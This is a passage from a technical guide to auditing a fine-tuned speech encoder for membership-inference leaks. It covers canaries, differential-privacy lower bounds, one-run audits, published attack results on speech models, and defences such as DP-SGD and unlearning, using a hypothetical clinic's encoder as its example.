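| Upper end of the interval below the limit set in advance, and no excess of flagged members | The average success of this attack is low, but a few people may still be exposed | Check that the attack could have found a leak, and state the upper limit on flagged members |
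| AUC near 0.5, but far more members than non-members flagged at a low FPR | The encoder probably exposes a few members | Examine those recordings and repeat the test on a retrained encoder |
| AUC clearly above 0.5, but TPR close to FPR at low rates | The leak is widespread but weak, with few confident identifications | Try calibrating the score for each recording |
| AUC clearly above 0.5, and TPR far above FPR at low rates | An attacker can identify some members with confidence | Calculate the precision for realistic priors |
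| AUC clearly below 0.5 | The score is reversed, the shadow encoders misled the attack, or the evaluation is faulty | Find the cause, then test any reversed score on fresh data |
| AUC high for the target and also for a blind baseline or control encoder | The groups differ in something other than membership, so the AUC does not measure the leak | Choose better-matched groups |

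## Checking that the attack could have found a leak

An attack's AUC may be near 0.5 because the encoder leaks little or because the attack is weak. To find out which, the auditor runs the same attack on a *positive control*, an encoder that is known to leak.

### Four checks on the attack

The easiest control is a deliberately overfitted encoder. The clinic's auditor could fine-tune the base checkpoint on 100 recordings for hundreds of passes, until the loss on them is far below the loss on held-out recordings. If the AUC is still near 0.5, the labels may be mixed up, or the score may not respond to membership.

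*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) used this kind of control on a model that generates artificial health records. The researchers randomly gave each patient one of two artificial markers, then scored how strongly the model favored the assigned marker over the other, with zero meaning no preference. After they deliberately overtrained the model on 1,000 patients, the average score was 0.969, and most scores were close to 1.

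This shows only that a test can find an enormous leak. The held-out shadow encoder, trained with the clinic's ordinary recipe, is a more realistic check. If the attack's AUC on that encoder is well above 0.5, the attack can find leaks of the size this recipe tends to produce. If not, the recipe may leak little, or the attack may miss small leaks.

Repeating recordings in training helps to measure how large a leak has to be before the attack finds it. The auditor divides a shadow encoder's 1,000 training recordings into five groups of 200, and includes 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of each recording. The number of passes stays the same, so the encoder hears a single copy as often as it would in the clinic's own training. The auditor then compares each group with 200 held-back recordings. The results might look like this (invented numbers):

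| Copies of each recording | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

With groups of this size, chance alone can move the AUC by about 0.06. The attack would probably detect memorisation as strong as that caused by four copies, but could miss the weaker memorisation caused by two. An auditor who reports an AUC near 0.5 for the target should also report this detection limit.

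For a calibrated attack such as LiRA, the last check is to add shadow models, for example from 8 to 16, 32 and 64, until both the AUC and the TPR at a low FPR stop rising. After that, more shadow models will not improve the attack with this score, but a different score might still do much better. Aerni and colleagues used 63 shadow models to attack a classifier built on MoCo, a self-supervised image encoder. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 2.0% of members when it used the classifier's confidence, and 23.6% when it used the similarity between the encoder's outputs for altered copies of the same picture.

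### Why tests of privacy defences have misled

This was part of a study of five defences against membership inference. Aerni and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations of such defences had three flaws. They averaged over all records, which hides the most exposed ones. They used attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defence. They also compared the defences with poor versions of DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

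The five defences work in different ways:

- HAMP disguises the model's confidence.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling too low.
- SELENA trains a model on the predictions of other models that did not see the record in question.
- DFKD trains a model on synthetic pictures.
- Self-supervised learning trains the encoder without labels. The researchers tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

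The evaluation of each defence used 64 models trained on CIFAR-10. Every model's training set contained the same 49,500 pictures, plus a random selection from 500 others, chosen so that each of the 500 was in the training sets of half the models. Each model was the target once, with the other 63 as its shadow models.

They first ran standard LiRA on 500 ordinary pictures. They then replaced these with 500 canaries, unusual pictures chosen to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones, and adapted the attack to the defence where necessary. The last two columns show the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1%.

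| Training | Accuracy on new pictures | Ordinary pictures, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
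| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD looked like the safest of the five defences in the standard test, but it was nearly the worst on canaries. The first two DP-SGD models leaked far less than any of the five, although they had too little noise for a meaningful mathematical guarantee. The third, which was trained for slightly more accuracy, lost this advantage.

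The last two columns use different pictures and, for some defences, different attacks. For MoCo, the two effects can be separated. The better attack raised the TPR from 2.0% to 23.6%, and the canaries then raised it to 65.0%. MoCo is the case most like a speech encoder, and its results suggest that an audit with a poorly chosen score and only typical recordings could miss most of the danger to unusual patients. But the study used only one collection of small pictures, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to speech.

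*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) supports the focus on unusual records, reporting that outliers are especially vulnerable even in models that do not overfit. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) criticise pooling the scores of many records to measure the TPR at a very low FPR. A pooled FPR of 0.1% over 500 records could mean that 495 never cause a false alarm and five each cause one 10% of the time. The canary results above also use pooled scores. Jälkö and colleagues propose corrections, the simplest of which need no extra computing.

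*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* makes the opposite criticism, concluding that these attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions and that relying on them leads developers to adopt defences that reduce accuracy too much. Both criticisms can be right. Aerni and colleagues gave their attacker shadow models trained on almost all of the target's data, and chose canaries that would leak. Their results show that a defence can fail someone badly, but not how often an outsider would succeed against an ordinary person.

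### Which speech canaries to insert

Before this study, *The Secret Sharer* (2018) inserted canaries, which are pieces of artificial text, into the training data of language models to measure what the models memorised. It recommends very unusual canaries to estimate the worst case and more typical ones to estimate the average.

Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, made canaries for speech recognition. A synthetic voice read seven random common words, and the researchers put each recording into the fine-tuning data between 1 and 16 times. They made another 20,000 recordings in the same way and held them back. They then measured the *exposure* of each canary $c$:

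$$\text{exposure}(c) = \log_2 20{,}000 - \log_2 \text{rank}(c),$$

where the rank is the canary's position among the held-back recordings when the most accurately transcribed comes first. The highest possible exposure is about 14.3. A canary that the model never trained on would average about 1.4.

At normal speed the canaries had low exposure, because the models could transcribe such recordings well without having heard them. The researchers then sped up the voice fourfold. Models that had never heard such fast speech got almost every character wrong, so an accurate transcript was clear evidence of memorisation. When the larger model had trained on 16 copies of a fast canary, the canary's exposure was almost always at the maximum. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) also used fast canaries and found an average exposure of 4.8 after a single insertion,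 roughly the score of a canary ranked in the top 4%.

Fast speech works here because it makes the link between sound and text hard to guess. An encoder trained on sound alone never learns that link, so its canaries need to sound unusual. Aerni and colleagues similarly found that wrong labels, which make good canaries for classifiers, did not make pictures more exposed to an attack on the self-supervised encoders, but that pictures from a different collection were more exposed.

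For the clinic's recording-level test, canaries could include fast speech, rare accents, damaged voices and odd room acoustics. Results in *Hearing the Whispers* from a fine-tuned text-to-speech model suggest other kinds to try. The recording-level attack had an AUC of 0.943 on recordings with less than 20% silence, but 0.748 on those with more than 60%. It also did better on recordings longer than five seconds than on those under two seconds (0.916 against 0.857), and on those with more high-frequency sound. Some of this may reflect how that attack compares recordings rather than what models memorise, so the clinic should try several kinds of canary on a shadow encoder first.

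For the speaker-level test, the clinic could create 100 synthetic speakers with ten recordings each. The auditor keeps five of each speaker's recordings for the test, and a coin flip decides whether the other five join the training data.

Random selection makes the test valid however strange the canaries are, as with the clinic's volunteers. All copies of a canary must be included or left out together, based on the same coin flip.

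The canaries should also differ from one another. Aerni and colleagues give the example of inserting many pictures of boats on land. The model would learn that boats can be on land, and could then fit the pictures without memorising each one. A hundred synthetic speakers from one text-to-speech system could have the same problem. These speakers would also add about 250 recordings to the clinic's 1,000, which could change the encoder noticeably. The clinic should therefore retrain a copy of the encoder with the canaries, and leave them out of the training data for the encoder it plans to release.

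### When canaries mislead

Canaries usually overstate the risk to an ordinary patient, because the auditor chose them to be easy for the model to memorize. A high TPR on fast synthetic speech does not mean an outsider could identify typical callers.

Canaries can also understate the risk. Fast speech may be a poor stand-in for the patient whose voice the encoder memorises most. The effect of repetition is hard to predict. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), random text was a weaker canary for language models than more natural text when it appeared fewer than 30 times. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns that canaries inserted early in training may give very different results from those inserted late, so the clinic should spread its canaries through training as it does the real recordings.

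Whether a canary can reveal a leak also depends on what the attacker can access. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) explains that a language model may memorise very unusual text but almost never generate it, so canaries made of such text miss leaks when the attacker sees only synthetic text.

Other records can make a canary more exposed. SELENA protected single mislabelled pictures fairly well, with an attack TPR of 13.8%, but the TPR rose to 52.7% when the audited pictures included a duplicate of each. Patients who call the clinic repeatedly and say nearly the same thing could be exposed in a similar way, so some canaries should have near-copies.

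### Differential privacy and attack rates

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one person's data, can change what a training procedure produces. As Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, define it, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

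for every set $S$ of possible outputs and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by adding or removing one record. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

To connect this with membership inference, let $D$ contain the recording $x$ and let $D'$ be the same dataset without it. Let $S$ be the set of trained encoders for which the attack calls $x$ a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR for $x$, and the one on the right is its FPR, so

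$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta .$$

If independent coin flips decide which recordings are in the training data, averaging over recordings gives the same limit for the overall rates. Rearranged, it becomes a lower bound on $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

If an attack has a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1%, and $\delta$ is negligible, this gives $\varepsilon \ge \ln 20$, or about 3.0, before allowing for sampling error.

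The AUC also gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The definition still applies with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, which limits how rarely the attack can miss members. Together, the two limits keep the AUC at or below $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ when $\delta$ is negligible. An AUC of 0.60 implies only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.41. But if the attack reaches that AUC by identifying 20% of members with certainty, its TPR at a 1% FPR implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.0.

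### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Differential privacy requires the inequality to hold for every pair of datasets and every set $S$, which means for every possible attack. One successful attack can therefore prove that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3, while a failed attack proves only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0, which is true of any procedure. Even if many attacks fail, another might succeed, or one of them might succeed on a different patient.

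An upper bound on $\varepsilon$ requires a mathematical proof about the training procedure. No such proof exists for the ordinary fine-tuning the clinic used, so its audit cannot provide an upper bound. If a developer has a proof, an audit can reveal mistakes in it or in the code. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, audited a flawed version of DP-SGD that divided each record's contribution by the batch size before limiting it, instead of afterwards. This made the added noise far too small, and the audit's lower bound exceeded the $\varepsilon$ that the developers had claimed.

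### One recording or one speaker

A guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Suppose a procedure guarantees $\varepsilon = 1$ for each recording, with a negligible $\delta$, and a patient contributed five recordings. Removing one recording can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to $e$, so removing all five can change it by a factor of up to $e^5$, or about 148. At an FPR of 0.1%, the guarantee limits the TPR to 0.27% for one recording but to 14.8% for the patient.

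The guarantee for the patient is therefore only $\varepsilon = 5$, and it gets weaker with every further recording. A guarantee that covers any change to one person's recordings does not weaken with more recordings, and it also protects each single recording. The clinic's patients care whether anyone can tell they were patients, so they need the guarantee per speaker.

### Auditing with one training run

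To estimate $\varepsilon$ directly from the definition, an auditor has to train hundreds of models with and without one record. Steinke and colleagues use many canaries in a single run instead:

1. Flip a fair coin for each canary, and train on those that land heads, together with the rest of the data.
2. Give every canary a membership score.
3. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and that the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about those in between.
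4. Count the correct guesses.

Under differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, the chance that any one guess is correct is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The guesses are not independent, because they all depend on the same trained model. But Steinke and colleagues prove that the auditor can analyze the number of correct guesses as if the guesses were independent, with a correction for $\delta$. For example, 80 correct guesses out of 100 give an estimate of 1.39 for $\varepsilon$ and a 95% confidence lower bound of about 0.96.

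The coin flips must be independent, so the clinic's choice of exactly 200 out of 400 volunteers does not meet the requirement. The clinic could instead form 200 matched pairs and flip a coin to choose one person from each, provided the definition of privacy compares datasets in which one person replaces another.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. The auditor could see every step of training and insert artificial updates to the model.

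| $\varepsilon$ guaranteed by proof | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from one run | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The bounds were looser when the auditor could only insert pictures and see the final model, and adding ordinary training data loosened them further. An auditor with only the clinic's embeddings would be in a similar position.

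Part of the gap is unavoidable. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify three kinds of leak that a single run can miss, and illustrate each with a simple procedure that has no privacy at all:

- Only a few records leak. A procedure that publishes one random record exposes that person completely, but tells the auditor nothing about the other canaries.
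- Bad outputs are rare. A procedure that usually publishes nothing, but occasionally publishes the whole dataset, will probably look safe in any one run.
- Canaries interfere with each other. If each record is a 0 or a 1 and the procedure publishes only whether their sum is odd, someone who knows all the other records can work out the last one. An auditor who has randomised them all can only guess.

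Xiang and colleagues also show that interference always keeps an audit from reaching the best possible accuracy, however good the attack. For a one-run audit to work well, the procedure has to draw at least as many independent pieces of random noise as there are canaries. With 10,000 canaries, each can affect a different number if the procedure adds noise to 10,000 numbers, but if it adds noise to only ten, the effects of thousands of canaries will mix. Without interference, their method gave nearly exact bounds for simple procedures, but a gap remained for DP-SGD on real training tasks even with 10,000 canaries.

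Researchers are still narrowing the gap. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using the bell-curve shape of the scores instead of turning them into yes-or-no guesses. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) looks for canaries that are easy to detect but interfere little with each other. It also notes that LiRA and RMIA do not suit one-run audits because they need shadow models. Without shadow models, a one-run audit cannot easily tell a memorised canary from one that would have scored high anyway.

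A single run makes most sense for an encoder that takes too much compute to train twice. The clinic's fine-tuning takes little compute to repeat, so the clinic would do better to insert a few hundred canaries at random into the fine-tuning data of each of its 64 shadow encoders, as Aerni and colleagues did with images, and calibrate the score for each canary.

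## How much speech models have been found to leak, and what lowers it

An auditor who measures an AUC of 0.62 can compare it with published results. Chen and colleagues' attack on speaker-recognition encoders had AUCs from 0.70 to 0.99 using recordings the encoders had not trained on. The high AUCs for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are probably due in large part to mismatched groups. Most other results are for systems that do more than produce embeddings.

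### Speech recognition

*The Audio Auditor* (Miao, Xue and colleagues, 2019) describes an early speaker-level attack that used only the text output of a speech recogniser. For each recording, the attack measured how similar this text was to the true words, which characters were missing or extra, the recording's length and the speaking speed. It summarised these measurements for each speaker and classified them with a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) trained on a shadow model's output. The attack was right 78.8% of the time, but length and speaking speed do not depend on the model, so some of this success could come from differences between the groups of speakers.

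The researchers also tried the attack on Apple's Siri. They treated an iPhone owner, whose recordings made up six test cases, as the member and 52 LibriSpeech readers as non-members. The attack had an accuracy of 89.8% and an AUC of 0.726. However, always guessing "non-member" would have been right in 52 of the 58 cases, or 89.7%. The researchers could not confirm that Apple had trained on the owner's recordings, and the attack may only have distinguished those recordings from audiobooks.

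In a 2021 study at Amazon, Shah and colleagues tested membership for single recordings and drew members and non-members from the same readers. Their attack used the recogniser's four most likely transcripts, and its precision and recall were both just over 60%. Most of the evidence came from transcription errors, because the target model got fewer words wrong in its training recordings (8.7%) than in new ones (14.8%).

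They also found that the attack's precision was above 75% for about 39% of the speakers, and concluded that some people are much more exposed than others. Much of this difference could be chance. The test used 10 hours each of member and non-member recordings. LibriSpeech's training parts have over 2,000 readers, so many speakers may have had only one or two recordings in each group. Suppose an attack flags recordings as members by flipping a coin. Among speakers with one recording in each group and at least one flagged, its precision is 100% for a third of them. Among those with two recordings in each group and at least one flagged, it is 100% for a fifth.

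Teixeira and colleagues looked for more evidence by altering each recording and measuring how the recogniser's loss changed, since a model may respond differently to altered copies of a training recording than to altered copies of a new one. They added random noise at eight levels and used gradients to find small changes that raised the loss quickly. The table shows the results of their same-speaker test of recordings and their test of speakers, using a shadow model with the target's architecture but different training data.

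| Evidence | AUC, recordings | TPR at 1% FPR, recordings | AUC, speakers | TPR at 1% FPR, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription errors | 0.773 | 5.6% | 0.828 | 8.5% |
| Losses | 0.923 | 0.0% | 0.815 | 6.2% |
| Losses, with and without disturbance | 0.930 | 12.8% | 0.842 | 7.9% |

Disturbing the recordings hardly changed the AUCs but seems to have helped the attack identify some recordings with confidence. The 0.0% in the table may be an artefact of tied scores. The test had 500 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only five false positives. If more than five non-members tied for the highest score, no threshold could flag any members without exceeding that rate.

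The disturbances also made the attack more dependent on a good shadow model. When the shadow model had the wrong architecture, they lowered the speaker-level AUC from 0.786 to 0.650. These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The later journal article, *Exploring features for membership inference in ASR model auditing* (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that loss-based evidence helps greatly with recordings but only a little with speakers.

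### Fine-tuned text-to-speech models

In September 2026, *Hearing the Whispers* reported attacks on three text-to-speech models: CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2. The researchers fine-tuned each model on VCTK and on a collection of British dialects. The attacker could see only the models' generated speech.

These models take a text and a voice sample as input. The attacker submits a recording as the voice sample and its exact words as the text, so that the model generates the same words while imitating the same voice. The speaker-level attack does this with three recordings of a person and uses a speaker-recognition encoder to compare the generated voice with the original. The recording-level attack aligns the generated speech with the original in time and compares their frame embeddings. An attack model trained on a shadow copy turns these similarities into a membership score.

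Speaker-level AUC ranged from 0.841 for XTTS-v2 on VCTK to nearly 1.0 for CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS on the dialects. Recording-level AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, the attack identified 85.3% of member speakers' samples and 28.1% of member recordings at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The speaker-level results may overstate what an attacker could learn from recordings that weren't used in training. The researchers drew the test recordings at random from all of the member speakers' recordings, including those used in training. If half of the 50 speakers in each model's test were members, about half of the members' VCTK test recordings and four fifths of their dialect test recordings would have been in the training data. This could partly explain why the dialect results were higher, although the researchers suggest that distinctive accents were the reason. The same split would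 leave about 25 non-member speakers, too few to show that the attack would wrongly flag only 1% of people.

In the main recording-level test, some non-members came from speakers the model had never trained on, so speaker-level leakage could have helped the attack. A repeat of the test used only speakers from the fine-tuning data. The ROC curve stayed clearly above chance, and the attack found a similar share of members at low false-positive rates. The models had therefore retained information about particular recordings as well as about voices.

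### Audio language models

Sun and colleagues (November 2026) found much weaker leakage when the attacker had only a recording. They tested three fine-tuned models, each with 640 members and 645 non-members. With samples of that size, chance alone can move the AUC about 0.032 from 0.5. Older attacks designed for text and video stayed within that range, with AUCs of at most 0.523.

Their own attack prompts the model to write 30 questions about a recording and answer them. It measures the model's confidence in its answers and keeps the strongest evidence. Its AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.60 on the three models, and it found 6% to 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

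The much higher AUC of about 0.82 with the original training questions and answers came partly from the text. With noise as loud as the recording, that AUC was still 0.58 or 0.59, while the AUC with generated questions fell to about 0.51 or 0.52.

In each model, a speech encoder converts sound into vectors, and a language model uses those vectors. The researchers trained only small additions to the language model, so the results provide little evidence about how much a speech encoder would leak if the clinic fine-tuned it.

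### What seems to raise the leak

More training increased leakage in both 2026 studies. In *Hearing the Whispers*, the recording-level AUC for CosyVoice2 rose from 0.692 after 2,500 training steps to 0.896 after 50,000 and 0.924 after 100,000. Sun and colleagues found that their attack's AUC on one model rose to 0.63 after five passes through the data. Training more parameters raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.67.

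Detailed knowledge of a training example helps the attacker too. On CosyVoice2, the recording-level AUC was 0.896 when the attacker had the full recording and its exact words. It fell to 0.837 when half of the main words were wrong, and to 0.690–0.746 when the attacker used only half of the recording or a noisy copy. For audio language models, using only the three generated questions closest to the training questions raised the AUC to 0.62 on one model and 0.68 on another, but an attacker can only select them by knowing the training questions.

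Fine-tuning on only a few speakers probably makes each of them easier to detect, but none of these studies varied the number of speakers while keeping everything else the same. Shah and colleagues found that speakers with high attack precision had, on average, two more training recordings than the others. This is weak evidence, for the same reason that their speaker-level precision is hard to interpret.

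The table brings the main results together.

| System | Unit tested | What the attacker uses | Non-members | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Speaker | One transcript per recording | Other speakers | 78.8% accuracy | Miao and colleagues |
| Speech recognition | Recording | Four likely transcripts | Same speakers | Precision and recall just over 60% | Shah and colleagues |
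| Speech recognition | Recording | Losses and gradients | Same speakers | AUC 0.930, TPR 12.8% at 1% FPR | Teixeira and colleagues |
| Speech recognition | Speaker | Losses and gradients | Other speakers | AUC 0.842, TPR 7.9% at 1% FPR | Teixeira and colleagues |
| Text-to-speech | Speaker | Generated speech | Other speakers | AUC 0.84 to nearly 1.0 | *Hearing the Whispers* |
| Text-to-speech | Recording | Generated speech and the exact words | Same and other speakers | AUC 0.80–0.90 | *Hearing the Whispers* |
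| Audio language model | Recording | Confidence in answers to generated questions | Random part of one collection | AUC 0.55–0.60, TPR 6–10% at 5% FPR | Sun and colleagues |
| Audio language model | Recording | Confidence, with the training questions and answers | Random part of one collection | AUC 0.82, TPR 41–44% at 5% FPR | Sun and colleagues |

The table cannot show which kind of system leaks most. The text-to-speech attacker knew the exact words of each recording, while the usual attacker on audio language models did not have the training text. The studies also differ in how long the models trained and how many recordings of each speaker they had. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so it cannot be converted into an AUC. Results from official training and test splits would be even harder to compare, because Dong and colleagues could tell training recordings from test recordings almost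 perfectly in some of those splits without using a model.

### Training that overfits less

Stopping training early seems to protect individual recordings better than it protects speakers. On CosyVoice2, it lowered the recording-level AUC from 0.896 to 0.748 and the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate from 28.1% to 3.6%. The speaker-level AUC fell only from 0.980 to 0.900, and the attack still found 54.3% of members at the same false-positive rate. *Hearing the Whispers* does not report how much early stopping reduced speech quality.

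Shah and colleagues reduced the attack's accuracy to 52% with stronger regularisation, but the recogniser then made so many errors that they considered it of limited use. The attack's precision was still above 75% for 25.3% of speakers, which they took as evidence that regularisation does not protect everyone. Random guessing could produce a share this high if most speakers had only one or two recordings in each group.

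Stronger evidence comes from *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance* (Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues, 2019), which attacked classifiers that identify speakers. On a collection of noisy recordings, a penalty on large weights cut the attack's accuracy from 82.8% to 55.8% and the classifier's accuracy from 77.8% to 69.1%. The attack still found 12.5% of members, with a precision of 93.9%. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, this means a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. An audit that reported only the attack's accuracy would have missed this leakage.

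Reducing overfitting need not make a model less accurate. The regularised image classifiers that Jebreel and colleagues trained leaked less and were slightly more accurate. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, training more parameters increased leakage and also improved transcription and question answering. The clinic therefore cannot use an encoder's accuracy to judge how much it leaks.

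### Less detailed outputs

A developer can also limit what users see. Lomnitz and colleagues tried this on a speaker classifier trained on LibriSpeech, along with several changes to training.

| Defence | Classifier's accuracy on new recordings | Attack accuracy | Attack precision | Attack recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 87.9% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Train the classifier to resist an attack | 80.4% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
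| Return only the order of the likely speakers | 95.0% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Train on another network's predictions | 89.1% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 99.6% |
| Require secret noise in the input | 92.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 83.7% |

The last three defences brought the attack close to chance, but this does not show that they stopped the leak. When the classifier returned only a ranking of the speakers, the attack correctly identified no members, because its attack model had learned to use probabilities that were no longer available. Against the classifier trained on another network's predictions, the attack classified almost everyone as a member. Members may still have tended to score higher, with the attack's threshold set in the wrong place, but the study does not report the AUC, which would show whether they did.

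An attacker adapting to this defence would apply it to a shadow model and train a new attack model on the shadow model's outputs. Lomnitz and colleagues do not describe testing the defence against such an attacker. The secret noise also offers weak protection, because legitimate users have to know how to add it, and any of them could run the attack.

Later attacks succeeded with very little output from the model. Miao and colleagues needed only transcripts. Sun and colleagues replaced the model's confidence with a measure of how consistently it answered the same question, and on one model the AUC fell only from 0.552 to 0.544. Hiding the more detailed outputs can still help, since the attack on speech recognition detected recordings much less reliably without access to the model's losses.

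The operator of a text-to-speech service could instead degrade the voice samples that users submit. On CosyVoice2, adding clearly audible noise reduced the speaker-level AUC only to 0.923. Keeping just the first fifth of each sample reduced it to 0.695 but would probably make the service much less useful.

### Differentially private training

In *Hearing the Whispers*, DP-SGD reduced the AUCs far more than the other remedies. The researchers fine-tuned CosyVoice2 on VCTK with two privacy limits.

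| Limit | AUC, speakers | AUC, recordings | TPR at 1% FPR, speakers | TPR at 1% FPR, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 4$ | 0.533 | 0.518 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.543 | 0.534 | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The proof alone guarantees much less protection. With a negligible $\delta$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 4$ still allows an AUC of up to 0.98 for the unit it protects. DP-SGD normally protects single training examples, so the guarantee would give almost no protection to a speaker with dozens or hundreds of recordings. The proof therefore does not guarantee the low speaker-level AUCs, which were measured with one attack.

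The study does not describe an attack adapted to private training or a test with canaries. It says that DP-SGD usually makes generated speech worse, but not by how much. A model that learned almost nothing from fine-tuning would also leak almost nothing, so without a measure of quality, the low AUCs do not show that DP-SGD can protect speakers and still produce a useful model.

In Aerni and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, the two DP-SGD models that best withstood adapted attacks on canaries were about 3 and 6 percentage points less accurate than the undefended model. This is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a speech encoder might lose, so the clinic would have to measure the loss for its own encoder.

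### Removing a speaker after training

A patient may withdraw consent after the clinic has trained its encoder. *Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by fine-tuning HuBERT to recognise speech from 100 VCTK speakers and then trying to remove five of them. The method uses a small network attached to the encoder's sixth layer to find the centre of each of these five speakers' embeddings. It then trains the encoder to move their embeddings away from these centres, while continuing to train it to transcribe the other 95 speakers.

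They compared the result with a model retrained without the five speakers, which successful unlearning should imitate. Their attack was a linear classifier that used the encoder's averaged internal vectors. They tested it on recordings that none of the models had trained on.

| Model | Word errors, unseen speakers | Word errors, removed speakers | Attack score, removed speakers | Attack score, other 95 speakers |
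|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.7% | 8.9% | 60.1% | 70.4% |
| Retrained without the five | 7.1% | 11.1% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 7.3% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 74.8% |
| Training to raise the loss on the five | 6.6% | 99.6% | 64.4% | 78.0% |

The method almost exactly matched the retrained model's attack score on the removed speakers and still transcribed their speech well. Continuing to train on the other 95 speakers left the attack score for the removed speakers unchanged at 60.5%. Raising the loss on the removed speakers destroyed the model's ability to transcribe them and made them easier to detect.

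The last column shows that the attack score for the remaining speakers rose from 70.4% to 74.8%, so these patients might become slightly easier to detect. Ok and colleagues treat a high score for this group as a sign that the method removed only what it was meant to remove.

The attack does not measure membership alone. In the encoder's early layers, it scored above 80% for the removed speakers even on the retrained model, which had never trained on them, so the classifier must have used differences in sound there. In the sixth layer, it scored 75% on the original model and 52% on the retrained one, which is better evidence that training had left a trace. However, the test involved only five removed speakers, and the removal method directly changed embeddings derived from the sixth layer. Ok and colleagues did not try a stronger attack designed to find what the method had left behind.

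Unlearning also cannot change copies of an encoder that people have already downloaded. The invented clinic keeps its encoder behind an interface, so it can replace the old version. Its fine-tuning takes little computation, and retraining from the base checkpoint without the patient's recordings would be simpler and more reliable than unlearning.

### Auditing again after a remedy

After any of these changes, the clinic has to repeat the audit with new shadow encoders trained the same way as the changed encoder. It should keep the original random split and test recordings, so that a different choice of volunteers cannot explain a lower AUC. As with the choice of a score, it should compare settings on shadow encoders and test only the final encoder.

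Suppose that the clinic halves the number of passes. The old attack model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.51, but an attack model trained on the new shadow encoders reaches 0.57. A hoarseness classifier built on the encoder drops from 88% to 86% accuracy on unseen volunteers (these numbers are invented). The auditor should report 0.57 as the new AUC, along with the two-point loss of accuracy. Because AUCs vary between training runs, the auditor should repeat the comparison on several shadow encoders trained with and without the remedy. The auditor should also check that unusual recordings and canaries have become harder to detect.

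## What a membership result does not show about privacy, and what it can prove

Even if every membership attack on the clinic's encoder had an AUC of 0.5, the encoder's embeddings could still identify callers or reveal their gender, accent or health. A membership test cannot detect such a leak, because the leak affects members and non-members equally.

This kind of leak matters when someone receives an embedding without the recording. Anyone who has the recording can already hear the accent or run another model on the audio. But a developer may store embeddings or send them to another company, believing they are safer than recordings.

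### What embeddings reveal about any speaker

*What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested this belief on four public encoders designed for general sounds such as alarms and coughs. The test used 100 two-second speech clips from five people in Common Voice. An attacker with one labelled clip of each person trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, then used it to identify the speakers of other clips. A second classifier predicted gender. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives each speaker or gender equal weight.

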